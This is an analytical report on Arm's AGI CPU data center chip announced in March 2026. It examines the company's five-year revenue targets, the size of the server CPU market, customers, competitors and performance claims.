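# Arm's five-year revenue targets for the AGI CPU and the share price jump of March 2026

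## What Arm announced and how the company makes money

Arm Holdings is a British company based in Cambridge that designs processors. It began in the early 1990s as a spin-out of the computer maker Acorn. The Japanese investment group SoftBank bought it in 2016 and still owns most of it, though some of the shares have traded on Nasdaq since 2023. By Arm's count, more than 350 billion chips containing its technology have shipped. Other companies sold practically all of them, using designs they bought from Arm.

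On 24 March 2026, at an event in San Francisco, Arm announced the AGI CPU, a data center processor and the company's first production chip. "AGI" is part of the brand name and doesn't mean that the chip has artificial general intelligence. The same day, Arm forecast annual revenue of about $15 billion from this line of chips by its fiscal year ending March 2031, and about $25 billion for the company as a whole, roughly five times its revenue at the time. Its shares rose about 15% the next day.

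### What a CPU does in a data center

A central processing unit, or CPU, is the general-purpose chip that runs programs. A server CPU has dozens or hundreds of cores, each running its own stream of instructions. CPUs do nearly everything in an ordinary cloud data center. When a person types a search, for example, CPUs in a server find the answer and send it back.

AI data centers also use accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs that do the huge volume of parallel arithmetic inside an AI model. The accelerators generate tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a model's answer. CPUs take in the request, hand it to the accelerators and return the result. *Announcing Arm AGI CPU*, the launch post by Mohamed Awad, head of Arm's cloud business, says CPUs also manage memory and storage, schedule jobs, and move data between systems.

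Agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, increases the work that CPUs have to do. An agent that processes a payroll or writes an analysis has to call tools and run programs on CPUs. Agents also send requests much faster than people can, and at all hours. Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, argued at the launch that CPUs are becoming the bottleneck, with expensive accelerators standing idle while requests queue. Haas has an interest in selling CPUs. The mechanism he describes is real enough, but the number of additional CPUs it requires is much less certain.

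Most server CPUs have long used the x86 architecture of Intel and AMD. Arm's architecture is the main alternative. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run Arm-based CPUs that they designed for their own data centers, and they pay Arm for the right to use its technology.

### Licences, royalties and compute subsystems

Under Arm's traditional arrangement, a chip company pays an upfront licence fee for access to a design, then a royalty on every chip it ships that is built around that design. *Building a $25 billion revenue business* (2026), Arm's slide deck for investors in Tokyo, includes a diagram of this arrangement, which Arm calls its IP (intellectual property) business. Arm (2026) reported in its shareholder letter of 6 May that it earned $2.61 billion in royalties and $2.31 billion in licence and other revenue in the year to March 2026.

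Arm books the licence fee for a particular design when it delivers the design or when the licence term starts, whichever is later, so the timing of a few big contracts can make a quarter's licence revenue unusually high or low. Many customers now subscribe to a library of current and future designs instead, and Arm spreads much of that income over the life of the contract. Royalties are steadier but arrive later. Haas put the lag at two to three years after the licence, because the customer has to finish its chip and sell it first. Much of the royalty income that new designs contribute to the 2031 forecast will therefore depend on licences that customers sign by about early 2029.

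Royalties are also a small share of a chip's price. Jason Child, the chief financial officer, told investors on 24 March that Arm receives about 5% of the price for a CPU design and about 10% for a compute subsystem (CSS). A CSS is a larger block in which Arm has already connected the processor cores to the surrounding circuitry and tested the whole, which leaves the customer less to engineer. Arm says that one customer estimated this saved it about 80 person-years of work, and that another was running Linux on production silicon less than 18 months after receiving the subsystem. Arm introduced compute subsystems three or four years ago, and they already account for almost 20% of its royalties.

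A finished chip takes the same progression one step further. Child explained the economics with an imaginary chip that sells for $1,000:

| What Arm sells | Arm's revenue | Arm's gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| CPU design | about $50 | about $50 |
| Compute subsystem | about $100 | about $100 |
| Finished chip | $1,000 | about $500 |

The price is illustrative, and Arm says in its slides that it does not represent what the AGI CPU costs. In the example, when a customer buys a finished chip instead of a compute subsystem, Arm's revenue from that chip is ten times as high and its gross profit five times as high. A dollar of chip revenue therefore brings Arm about half as much gross profit as a dollar of royalties, so $15 billion of chip sales is not directly comparable with $4.9 billion of licences and royalties.

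Selling chips also exposes Arm to higher costs and bigger losses if it misjudges demand. In the year to March 2026, its cost of sales was $121 million, about 2.5% of its $4.92 billion revenue. A chip business with $15 billion of revenue and the gross margin of at least 50% that Child forecast could have a cost of sales of up to $7.5 billion a year, including manufacturing, packaging and testing. If Arm overestimates demand, it may have paid for chips it can't sell, on top of the wasted engineering work that a licensing company would also face.

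### The AGI CPU

The first AGI CPU has up to 136 cores and a power rating of 300 watts. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, fabricates it on its 3-nanometer process as two pieces of silicon that work as one chip. The cores come from Neoverse V3, a compute subsystem that Arm also licenses to others. Arm's customers could therefore already build such a chip themselves if they had the engineers, the money and a couple of years. Arm is now selling them a finished one.

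Low power use is the main selling point. Arm's standard air-cooled rack holds 30 servers with two chips each, for a total of 8,160 cores. At 300 watts each, the 60 chips draw at most 18 kilowatts, half of what the rack can supply, which leaves the rest for memory and other parts. Arm claims more than twice the performance per rack of the latest x86 systems, based on its internal estimates.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is the lead partner and helped develop the chip. Arm also named other launch customers, including OpenAI. At the launch, Arm said that customers already had chips to evaluate and could place orders, and that production would start by the end of 2026. Cherney, reporting for Reuters the same day, put volume production in the second half of 2026.

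The $15 billion target depends on sales of several chips. Arm has committed to an AGI CPU 2 and an AGI CPU 3, and Cherney reported that it plans a new design every 12 to 18 months. At a briefing in Tokyo on 30 March, Arm (2026) told investors that by the target year, when the first chip will be about five years old, it expects the third to be ramping into high volume, adding to sales of the earlier two.

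### The targets and the calendar

Child forecast "an exponential ramp to around $15 billion in FYE31" in chip revenue, with the first material revenue in FYE28. He added "another $10 billion of IP revenue", for total revenue of $25 billion and earnings of more than $9 a share. The earnings figure is non-GAAP and leaves out some costs, mainly share-based pay. Both revenue figures are for a single year, not five-year totals.

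FY31, also written FYE31, is Arm's fiscal year from 1 April 2030 to 31 March 2031. It ends five years after FY26, which ended on 31 March 2026, a week after the announcement. "Within five years", "by 2031" and "in FY31" therefore all refer to the same twelve months. "By 2030" can mean much the same, since three quarters of FY31 falls in calendar 2030. For example, Child spoke of a market of more than $100 billion in FYE31, and Arm's letter in May used "by 2030" for a market of that size.

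MarketBeat's *ARM Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* places the first production sales in the fourth quarter of FY27, which is January to March 2027. This fits with production starting by the end of 2026.

| | FY25 | FY26 | FY31 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP business | $4.007 billion | $4.920 billion | about $10 billion |
| AGI CPU chips | none | none | about $15 billion |
| Total revenue | $4.007 billion | $4.920 billion | about $25 billion |
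| FY31 total as a multiple of the year | 6.2 | 5.1 | |

The bottom row shows why some reports describe a fivefold increase and others a sixfold one. On 24 March, FY25 was the last year for which Arm had published full results, and $25 billion is a little over six times that year's revenue. But FY26 was almost over, and Arm's charts used an estimate for it, with the last quarter at the midpoint of the company's guidance. That works out at about $4.90 billion, close to the Wall Street estimate of $4.91 billion that Cherney quoted, and makes the increase fivefold. FY26 is the better base because Arm counts its five years of growth from then, while a sixfold rise from FY25 would take place over six years.

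To meet its targets, Arm has to increase revenue by about $20 billion between FY26 and FY31. Three quarters of that increase is supposed to come from selling chips, a business Arm did not yet have, while the IP business only has to double.

### What kind of statement this is

Arm's revenue targets are a forecast by management, based on its own assumptions. The slides from Arm's investor session open with a page of legal warnings, which says that forward-looking information "is not a guarantee of future performance" and that the company takes on no obligation to update it. The risks listed there include Arm's entry into new business areas and its reliance on other companies to manufacture, package and test its products. Every listed American company prints something similar, partly because US securities law gives some protection from lawsuits to forecasts that carry meaningful warnings. Arm's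 warnings are also accurate, because it had never entered this kind of business or had its own products manufactured, packaged and tested before.

The chart of chip revenue is labeled "Based on estimates" and gives a figure only for FY31. The published file still contains a note asking the designer to fade out the tops of the other columns so that readers can't tell what they represent. Arm gave some hints about the years in between, but it clearly did not want investors to hold it to a figure for each year.

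Arm's quarterly guidance is much firmer than its FY31 figures, which are approximate and have no range. In February, Arm issued guidance for March-quarter revenue of $1.47 billion, plus or minus $50 million. Child affirmed that guidance separately in the same talk, and actual revenue was $1.49 billion.

The $15 billion is a target, not a total of orders placed. At the launch, Child said, Arm had "line of sight" to more than $1 billion of chip demand over two years, most of it in FY28. David Gibson, an analyst at MST Financial, asked whether the customers' commitments had minimums, or fixed volumes and prices. Haas did not say, but answered that Arm was confident in its numbers and had taken "a very conservative view". Six days later, in Tokyo, Ian Thornton, Arm's vice president of investor relations, said Haas was very confident and could see several ways to reach $15 billion with Arm's existing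 customers. But Thornton added that "it's five years out, so there are lots of uncertainties", and mentioned war and a credit crisis.

I'd put the status of the number somewhere between a plan and a hope.

### What the forecast depends on

Arm's chip revenue in FY31 will equal the size of the data center CPU market multiplied by Arm's share of it, or equivalently the number of chips sold multiplied by their average price. A forecast that looks modest as a market share therefore still has to imply a plausible number of chips at a price customers will pay. Supply also limits revenue, because Arm cannot sell chips that TSMC has no room to make, and customers cannot use them without memory, which was already short when Arm made the announcement.

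Arm's chip revenue depends on the size of the market multiplied by Arm's share of it, so modest shortfalls in both would compound. If each came in a fifth below plan, chip revenue would be $9.6 billion instead of $15 billion. A market that outgrew Arm's estimate could make up for a smaller share.

Arm's targets include $10 billion in revenue from its IP business and $15 billion from chips. If the chips earned nothing but the IP business still met its target, Arm would have twice its FY26 revenue, provided the chip venture had not driven away the licensees that now compete with it. Profit depends on the mix of the two, because at the margins Arm forecasts, the $10 billion from designs would bring in more gross profit than the $15 billion from chips.

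## How large a market for server processors the target assumes

Child told Arm's investors on 24 March that the data center CPU market was worth $24 billion a year, and forecast more than $100 billion in FY31. Reaching $100 billion in five years would require growth of about 33% a year. Arm's $15 billion target would then be at most 15% of the market, which seems modest for a company whose architecture Amazon, Google and Microsoft already use, but it is less clear whether the market will grow that large.

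### From $2.4 billion to $100 billion

Child first estimated what Arm could earn from server CPUs without selling chips. If every data center CPU contained a compute subsystem, Arm's 10% royalty on $24 billion of chips would come to $2.4 billion a year. That is a generous upper limit, because only the largest cloud companies design their own chips. Selling finished chips lets Arm compete for the full $24 billion, including sales to telecoms operators, smaller cloud companies and ordinary businesses that would never take a licence. The remaining $76 billion or more has to come from market growth.

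The starting figure looks about right. AMD (2026), in slides from July, put the data center CPU market at about $26 billion in 2025. Arm's own presentations don't quite agree with each other. Arm's *CEO Keynote*, the slide deck from the launch, gives the royalty opportunity as about $3 billion, which at 10% would mean a $30 billion market. From there, the market would need to grow 27% a year to reach $100 billion. Some vagueness is unavoidable because a chip that a cloud company designs for its own use often has no sale price, so anyone who includes it in the market has to estimate one.

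Child acknowledged that the forecast might be higher than others investors had seen. He defended it by saying that Arm knows its customers' product plans, and that agents would raise both the number of CPUs those customers buy and the price of each. Outsiders can't check the plans because they are confidential.

### Four times as many cores per gigawatt

The main argument for growth is Haas's claim that a one-gigawatt data center, which has about 30 million CPU cores today, will need 120 million once agents do much of the work. Arm estimates that agents request tokens at more than 15 times the rate people do, and agents also need CPUs to run their tools.

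On Arm's May earnings call, Haas said the growth would come mostly from separate racks of CPUs that schedule and manage the agents' work. He expected less from head nodes, the CPUs that sit beside a group of accelerators and feed them, because the accelerator's design largely fixes how many head nodes it needs. In StatementDog's transcript of the call, *ARM Holdings PLC (ARM) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, he forecasts a need for more than four times today's CPU capacity. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him more fully as saying "more than four times the current CPU capacity per gigawatt". Companies are also building more gigawatts, so a fourfold rise per gigawatt means a much larger rise in total.

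The Next Platform's *Arm Comes Full Circle With Homegrown, AI-Tuned Server CPU* (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt site holds 500,000 to 600,000 accelerators and some 300,000 CPUs with about 100 cores each. With 120 million cores, the site would have a million CPUs or more. The ratio would rise from roughly one CPU for every two accelerators to two CPUs for every accelerator.

Arm's slides give no source for either core count. The 30 million figure describes existing sites, whose owners could confirm or correct it. The 120 million figure is an assumption about how people will use agents in several years, and nothing in the slides connects it to the fifteenfold rise in requests. Arm labels the $100 billion figure "Based on estimates".

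The extra cores also need power. At full load, 120 million cores would draw about 265 megawatts using the AGI CPU, which has 136 cores and draws 300 watts. That is more than a quarter of the site's power, compared with 66 megawatts for 30 million cores. The 120 million cores would draw about 470 megawatts using Intel's 128-core server chip, which The Next Platform lists at 500 watts. Arm reasonably presents this as a reason to buy efficient chips. But even with Arm's chip, the owner of a site with a fixed power supply would have to take about 200 megawatts from something else, most likely accelerators. The owner would do that only if a lack of CPUs was leaving accelerators idle.

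The size of the market in dollars also depends on how many gigawatts companies build and what each core costs. The Next Platform cites estimates of 100 to 150 gigawatts of additional AI capacity. If companies built that evenly over five years, with 120 million cores per gigawatt, they would buy 2.4 to 3.6 billion cores a year. Those cores would cost $35 billion to $53 billion a year at about $15 each, based on the price of just under $2,000 that Arm gave investors for comparable x86 chips. At about $62 each, based on AMD's list price for its 192-core chip, they would cost $150 billion to $225 billion a year.

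Arm's $100 billion is within that range, but the range is too wide for this to be strong support. The calculation is more useful for showing how much the market estimate depends on the fourfold increase in cores per gigawatt. If sites stay at 30 million, all of those dollar figures fall by three quarters.

### What others forecast

Arm's figure was high when Haas and Child presented it. Within four months it was one of the lower ones.

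| Forecaster | Date | Server CPU market | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | November 2025 | about $60 billion in 2030 | about 18% a year |
| Arm | March 2026 | more than $100 billion in FY31 | about 33% a year |
| AMD | May 2026 | more than $120 billion in 2030 | more than 35% a year |
| UBS | about May 2026 | $170 billion in 2030 | fivefold in total |
| AMD | July 2026 | about $220 billion in 2030 | more than 50% a year |

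The earlier AMD figures come from TIKR's *AMD Server CPU Market Just Doubled to $120 Billion* (2026) and Duprey's *The $120 Billion Growth Driver Sitting Inside AMD’s AI Juggernaut* (2026). Both report that AMD attributed the May revision to AI agents. The UBS forecast appears in a Particle News digest, *AMD lifts server CPU outlook as agentic AI fuels new demand*.

In a later keynote, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Rene Haas on CPU TAM*, Haas recalled that people had found the March forecast too aggressive, and said that others were now using numbers almost twice as large. He remembered his own forecast as $100 billion to $120 billion. In similar remarks reported later by Digital Today, the figure was more than $120 billion.

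The forecasts don't measure exactly the same thing. Calendar 2030 ends three months before FY31, a difference worth several billion dollars in a market growing by a third or more each year. A fivefold rise to $170 billion implies that UBS started from about $34 billion, well above Arm's $24 billion, so the bank used either a later starting year or a wider definition. AMD divides its July total into general-purpose servers, hosts for accelerators and servers for agents, so it is unclear how it counts chips that cloud companies design for themselves. Arm clearly includes those. Child said that Arm's own chips would not capture all of the $100 billion, because some customers would keep building their own from Arm's designs.

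The forecasters broadly agree on how many more CPUs agents will need. UBS expected three to five times as many cores per user and per GPU. AMD suggested that data centers could move from one CPU for every four or eight GPUs to about one per GPU, and Futurum's *Arm’s $15 Billion CPU Opportunity Hinges on Agentic Data Center Design* projected much the same. AMD's starting ratio has far fewer CPUs per GPU than The Next Platform's, probably because AMD counts only the CPUs that work directly with GPUs.

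Haas thinks chip ratios are a poor guide. The biggest accelerators are already about as large as chipmaking equipment can print, while he expects CPUs to go from 136 cores to 256 or even 512. The number of CPU cores per accelerator could therefore rise several times over even if the ratio of CPUs to accelerators stayed the same.

The agreement among these forecasts should give Arm some comfort, but AMD sells server CPUs and benefits from a large forecast just as Arm does. Nvidia has an interest too. Arm's chief executive told investors that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just predicted a multi-billion-dollar business in CPUs. UBS doesn't sell chips, but bank analysts rely heavily on what chip companies tell them. AMD's forecast for 2030 also rose from $60 billion to $220 billion in about eight months. Demand may have changed that much, but the forecast could fall just as quickly.

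### Evidence of demand in 2026

Sales so far support the higher forecasts. In May, AMD (2026) reported that agents were increasing demand for CPUs and said it expected server growth to speed up "as we scale supply to meet demand", which suggests that customers wanted more chips than it could deliver. In August, AMD (2026) reported that its data center revenue had more than doubled in a year, but that figure includes GPUs, so it doesn't measure CPU demand alone.

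The November results are more useful because they show server sales separately. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that AMD's data center revenue rose 97% to $8.5 billion in the third quarter, and that server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses both more than doubled. AMD had predicted growth of more than 80%. Lisa Su, its chief executive, said that cloud companies had added a lot of CPU capacity for agents.

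AMD's sales can grow faster than the market if it takes customers from Intel, and higher prices would also raise its sales. But Arm's data center royalties also more than doubled in the year to March, so buyers were not simply switching from Arm-based chips to AMD's.

AMD's plans for 2027 give a rough check on Arm's growth rate, and they suggest the market is growing faster than Arm assumed. SentiSense's *AMD lifts its 2030 AI market estimate to $2 trillion* (2026) reports a target of about $70 billion in data center revenue for that year, with a little over $40 billion from GPUs and most of the rest from server CPUs. If AMD's server CPU revenue came to $25 billion, about the size of the whole market in Arm's March estimate, and AMD kept the 46% share it reported in July, the total market would be about $54 billion. Growth of 33% a year from Arm's $24 billion gives only $42 billion after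 two years. The total would be even higher than $54 billion if AMD's 46% excludes Arm-based chips, and lower if AMD misses its target.

Direct measurements of how agents use CPUs are much scarcer. Futurum cites research from Georgia Tech and Intel, which sells CPUs, in which running tools on CPUs took up to 90.6% of the total time in representative agent tasks. This supports the mechanism Haas described, since the accelerator can do little for a task while the tool runs. But the figure is a share of waiting time, so it can't be used to work out how many CPUs are needed. A single cheap core could cause most of the delay in a task even if the accelerator accounts for almost all of the cost.

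Futurum's other example is from Anyscale, which makes software for running AI across many machines. Anyscale cut the number of GPUs a job needed by a factor of eight by separating its CPU stages from its GPU stages, so that GPUs were no longer reserved while CPUs worked. The job's ratio of CPUs to GPUs would have risen sharply even if Anyscale had added no CPUs. A move towards one CPU per GPU could therefore come partly from customers buying fewer GPUs, which would not increase Arm's sales.

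### What could make the market smaller

A slowdown in AI construction would hurt Arm's target most. AMD's $220 billion forecast for CPUs accompanies a forecast that accelerator sales will grow from about $200 billion in 2025 to $1.4 trillion in 2030, and Arm's market figures include about $1 trillion of accelerators in FY31. Awad told Arm's investors that growth in accelerators was driving demand for CPUs. If companies built half as many gigawatts of AI capacity, they would need half as many CPUs for it, however heavily each agent used them. Ordinary servers would still sell, but in March they and existing AI sites together made up a $24 billion market.

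Customers may also be able to run more agents on each processor. While an agent waits for a database or a person's approval, good scheduling software can give its core to another agent. Chip companies have little reason to assume this sharing in their marketing. When AMD compares how many agents different chips can support, it uses the number of threads (the streams of instructions a chip can run at once) as a stand-in for agents, and warns that real capacity will vary with the workload.

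Newer chips also do more work per core. By AMD's estimates, its latest top server chip has a third more cores than the previous one, does about 1.8 times as much work on a standard benchmark, and has a list price about 24% higher. A dollar buys roughly 44% more computing than it did a generation earlier. If that continued for two or three generations, a fourfold rise in the work CPUs have to do would require much less than a fourfold rise in spending. But cheaper computing could lead people to run more agents, and Haas is counting on it. He told investors that the more computing power agents have, the more of them people start.

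Some of the work could move off CPUs. GPUs can already handle some data processing and database search, but they are badly suited to running a web browser or a payroll program, and agents use a lot of such software. Moving data around is easier to shift off CPUs, and networking chips called data processing units already do part of it. Nearly all of these chips contain Arm technology, but Arm counts them in a separate $55 billion market for networking, so work that moved to them would bring Arm royalties but no AGI CPU revenue. Losing work to other chips seems a smaller risk than a fall in construction.

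Haas has responded to doubts about the estimate by saying it may be too low. At the launch he told Arm's investors that "we may be under-calling that number", meaning the fourfold increase, and in May he said that Arm probably had. He also said that the forecast already allowed for shortages of memory, energy and equipment. He argued, among other things, that Nvidia would hardly have begun selling CPUs on their own if the market were small. That is a reasonable argument, and the sales figures since March support him. But Nvidia's entry also means that buyers can choose its CPUs instead of the AGI CPU.

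### What share Arm would need

The $15 billion target is easier to reach in a larger market. The last column below shows Arm's revenue at each market size if its share is 15%.

| Market in FY31 | Growth a year from $24 billion | Share needed for $15 billion | Arm's chip revenue at a 15% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 16% | 30% | $7.5 billion |
| $100 billion | 33% | 15% | $15 billion |
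| $150 billion | 44% | 10% | $22.5 billion |
| $220 billion | 56% | 7% | $33 billion |

If the market for data center CPUs is worth $50 billion, a little less than AMD expected in November 2025, Arm would need almost a third of it within about four years of its first production sales. I find that share hard to believe. If the market is worth $150 billion, Arm would need a tenth of it, and even half that share would bring in $7.5 billion from chip sales.

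These percentages understate the difficulty, because much of the market isn't open to Arm's chips. At the launch, J.P. Morgan analyst Harlan Sur told Haas that he counted seven other companies selling or designing Arm-based processors, and argued that they already covered the whole opportunity. Haas replied that the need for power-efficient computing was already moving buyers from x86 to Arm, and that Arm could win customers among businesses it hardly serves today because they run older software. When another analyst asked about cloud companies designing their own chips, Haas said he didn't think they could make one for every application, but then said maybe they could.

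The Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya pointed out on Arm's May call that AMD expected to keep about half the market. Haas joked that if AMD, Intel and Arm each had 50%, the total would be a crazy number. If AMD took half of a $120 billion market, Arm's $15 billion would be a quarter of what was left. Intel, Nvidia and the cloud companies that make their own chips would split the other $45 billion.

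UBS's forecast is more favorable to Arm. In a $170 billion market, it puts the share of Arm-based chips of all kinds at 40% to 45%, or $68 billion to $77 billion. Arm would need about a fifth of that to meet its target, with its licensees supplying the rest.

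## Who would buy the chip, and who competes for the same buyers

Arm's forecast assumes no chip sales to Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so the $15 billion has to come from Meta, AI companies such as OpenAI, smaller cloud companies, telecoms operators and ordinary businesses. AMD, Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm compete for the same orders.

### The named customers

Haas told Arm's investors in March that the companies whose logos it had shown that day were all customers with orders to come, and that none of them was merely evaluating the chip. Arm has since added Oracle. These are the main names and what they plan to do with the AGI CPU:

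| Customer | Business | Planned use |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Social networks | Head nodes, agents and general-purpose servers |
| OpenAI | AI models | Mainly head nodes |
| Cerebras | AI accelerators | Head nodes |
| Positron | AI accelerators | Head nodes |
| SK Telecom, with Rebellions | Telecoms operator and accelerator maker | Head nodes in a joint server |
| Cloudflare | Internet services | Agents, general-purpose servers and network traffic |
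| F5 | Networking | Network traffic |
| SAP | Business software | Servers on its own premises |
| Oracle | Cloud computing | Servers to rent out from autumn 2027 |

Most of these descriptions come from Arm's executives, including Haas on the *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in July. Customers have been vaguer. In a statement on Arm's website, Stephanie Cohen, Cloudflare's chief strategy officer, said only that her company needs infrastructure that "scales efficiently across our global network". SK Telecom's plan is more specific but still at the testing stage. According to Arm's *The agentic inflection point*, the operator will validate the joint server in its own AI data center, for national AI models and telecoms work.

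Five of the nine entries involve a company that has its own accelerator but no server CPU. Meta's accelerator is called MTIA, and OpenAI has developed one with Broadcom. Selling to such companies appears to be Arm's clearest opportunity, because they need a CPU and may not want to buy it from Nvidia, whose accelerators compete with theirs.

Awad told investors that the chip began when Arm was trying to win over another hyperscaler and the others were already using its designs. That customer liked Arm's compute subsystem but said it was in no position to build a CPU. This description fits Meta, which also had to move its software from x86. Haas said Meta's engineers first asked whether they could do this, then decided that the power savings were too large to ignore.

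Oracle will be a harder test for the chip because it buys from almost every chipmaker. The AGI CPU will be the third Arm-based option in Oracle's cloud, after chips from Ampere and Nvidia, according to 吳's *甲骨文雲2027年將推Arm AGI CPU 安謀晶片雲端市佔躍升* (2026). Oracle is also planning services that use AMD's sixth-generation EPYC and Intel's Diamond Rapids, according to 电脑商情在线's *打造 Oracle Cloud Infrastructure 的下一个十年* (2026). Oracle's customers will be able to rent rival chips and compare what they get for the money, and unless they choose the AGI CPU, Oracle will have little reason to order many more.

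Arm had no Chinese customers to announce in March, though Haas said he knew of no US export rules that would restrict the chip. By July, he was reporting several new customers in the United States and China, without naming them.

It is unclear how much of the $15 billion would come from the largest customers. When Evercore analyst Mark Lipacis asked about this, Haas predicted a very diverse customer base. Later in the same session, Awad said Arm was pursuing the next largest consumers of computing and would not go to "every mom-and-pop shop" because of the support they require. In Tokyo, Thornton said Arm could reach the target with either a few large customers or many smaller ones. Awad's description suggests that Arm will depend on a few large customers, at least for the first years.

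### Three of the largest buyers are left out

Thornton said at Arm's briefing in Tokyo on 30 March that the forecast assumes Amazon, Microsoft and Google will continue to develop their own chips, and that the $15 billion comes only from new customers. This makes the forecast more cautious, since any sales to the three would be extra. It also means Arm's success at those companies so far doesn't count towards the target.

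According to 凤凰网's *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润降45%* (2026), Arm says that Arm-based servers rose from 15% of servers at the top hyperscalers in 2024 to more than 50% in 2025, and it expects more than 60% by the end of 2026. The latest figure makes more sense as a share of newly installed servers, because companies keep servers for about five years and could hardly have replaced a third of them in one. 吳 instead describes it as a share of all the servers these companies run. Arm attributes the rise to chips from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which bring it royalties.

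Arm doesn't publish how much of the CPU market Amazon, Microsoft and Google account for, so the table below shows three possibilities for a $100 billion market in FY31. The last column assumes that Arm-based chips reach a 60% share among the remaining buyers, the same share expected at the top hyperscalers by the end of 2026.

| Share of the market held by the three | Left for other buyers | Arm's share needed for $15 billion | Share needed of Arm-based chips alone |
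|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $60 billion | 25% | 42% |
| 50% | $50 billion | 30% | 50% |
| 60% | $40 billion | 38% | 63% |

In the middle case, the other buyers would have to switch to Arm-based chips as thoroughly as the hyperscalers have, and choose Arm's own chip half the time. If they switched only as far as the hyperscalers had by 2024, they would spend $7.5 billion on Arm-based chips of all kinds, half of Arm's sales target for its own chip. If the market reached AMD's figure of $220 billion, Arm would need about 23% of the Arm-based chips in the middle case, rather than half.

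Sales to the three companies could make up some of a shortfall. Haas pointed out that several customers with very capable design teams still buy finished Arm-based chips from others. In the middle case, if 60% of the three companies' purchases were Arm-based, they would still spend about $20 billion a year on x86 chips. Winning a tenth of that would bring Arm $2 billion.

### Who else sells server CPUs

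Harlan Sur of J.P. Morgan objected that seven companies already covered the market with Arm-based chips. Four of them (Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple) design chips for themselves, which weakens his objection. The other three (Nvidia, Qualcomm and MediaTek) sell chips to others.

After Haas answered Sur, Awad added that well over 10,000 companies rent servers with Arm's Neoverse cores in the cloud, and that some want to run the same software on their own premises. Software tuned for Neoverse in one cloud generally works in another, so it should also work on the AGI CPU with little change. SAP's plan fits this argument well. This compatibility is a real advantage over x86 for those companies, but 10,000 customers renting some servers could still add up to modest chip sales, and Arm gave no estimate.

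Thornton went further in Tokyo, saying that companies such as Meta, Cloudflare and SAP had no choice because there was "nobody to sell you a chip". He must have meant an Arm-based chip, since AMD and Intel will sell x86 chips to anybody. Even so, he was exaggerating, because Ampere already made Arm-based server chips for sale. SoftBank, Arm's majority owner, had bought Ampere for $6.5 billion, according to The Next Platform. Thornton said that Ampere's work had no connection with the AGI CPU, so SoftBank now has two separate businesses selling server chips.

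Nvidia is probably the most dangerous Arm-based rival. Thornton had said that Nvidia seemed to want to sell whole systems and was optimizing its Vera CPU to work with its Rubin accelerators. But in October, Roach (2026) reported in *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment* that Vera was generally available on its own in Oracle's cloud, about a year before the AGI CPU is due there. Nvidia already sells accelerators to many of the companies Arm is courting. Qualcomm has also announced an Arm-based data center CPU, the Dragonfly C1000.

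AMD and Intel already supply most of the customers that haven't switched to Arm. A business that stays with x86 doesn't have to port or retest its software, which matters more to an ordinary company with old programs than to Meta. AMD expects to keep about half the market, and its sixth-generation EPYC chips will compete with the AGI CPU from the start.

Intel's most similar products are Sierra Forest and Clearwater Forest, which use many small, efficient cores. Like the AGI CPU, they run one thread on each core, while many server chips run two. A second thread can keep a core busier when the first is waiting, but the two have to share the core's memory bandwidth. Awad argued at the launch that agents need about 4 to 6 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth per core, and that sharing it would leave expensive accelerators waiting. A reporter from The Register pointed out that this was also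 an argument for Intel's chips. Awad told him to look at their memory bandwidth, and said Intel had concentrated on fitting in as many cores as possible. The AGI CPU offers 6 gigabytes per second per core.

In July, Vivek Arya of Bank of America raised the concern that Nvidia, Amazon and Google each design CPUs and accelerators together, while Arm has only a CPU to offer. Haas replied that Google's switch from x86 chips to its own Arm-based Axion to run its accelerators showed there was room for Arm alongside custom designs. That switch helps Arm's licensing business, but Google is one of the companies that the chip forecast leaves out. More relevantly, Haas also said that Arm could use Nvidia's NVLink Fusion, which lets customers connect other companies' CPUs and accelerators to Nvidia's. However, the first AGI CPU has a standard PCIe connection instead, and Haas had nothing to announce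 about later ones.

### Performance and power claims

Arm estimated that the AGI CPU delivers more than twice the performance per rack of x86 systems. TechSpot wrote around the time of the launch that this estimate needed a lot of outside validation, and that the testing firm Signal65 was already looking at it.

In October, Arm published a more detailed comparison. Uko (2026), in *Arm says its AGI CPU delivers nearly 2X the performance per rack*, reports an average lead of 20% per chip over AMD's EPYC 9755 in seven agentic workloads and, based on a model, nearly double the performance per rack. The headline refers to an independent analysis, but the result isn't independent, because Arm developed the method with Fujitsu, Meta and OpenAI, two of which are its customers. Those companies know what they need a CPU to do, which makes the choice of workloads more credible.

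Most of the difference between 20% and double probably comes from power. AMD rates the EPYC 9755 at 500 watts and Arm rates its chip at 300, so the same power can run 1.67 times as many of Arm's chips. Multiplying that by 1.2 gives 2.0. This estimate ignores memory, networking and rack space, but it shows why the claim matters most to customers who are short of power. For a customer with power to spare, the advantage is closer to 20%, and price could easily matter more.

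At the launch, George Cozma of the website Chips and Cheese asked Awad why the chip's product brief listed a power rating of 420 watts when Arm's slides listed 300. Awad thought the 420 figure might be a typo, and said the chip certainly didn't go that high. The product brief on Arm's website now lists 300 watts. At 420 watts, the same rough calculation would give an advantage of about 1.4 times instead of 2.

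AMD also has a newer generation of chips than the fifth-generation EPYC 9755. If its latest top chip improves on agentic workloads by close to the 1.8 times that AMD estimates for a standard benchmark, AMD has overtaken the AGI CPU in performance per chip before Arm's first production sales. Arm may still lead in performance per watt, depending on how much power the new chips use.

Nvidia's claims for Vera resemble Arm's. Haas told analysts in July that Vera had up to 50% higher performance than comparable x86 systems and twice their energy efficiency. Tom's Hardware ran its own benchmarks on a Vera server and found a large lead in memory bandwidth over a server with two Intel Xeon 6 chips. Memory bandwidth is also one of the AGI CPU's main selling points, and customers have better evidence of it for Nvidia's product than for Arm's.

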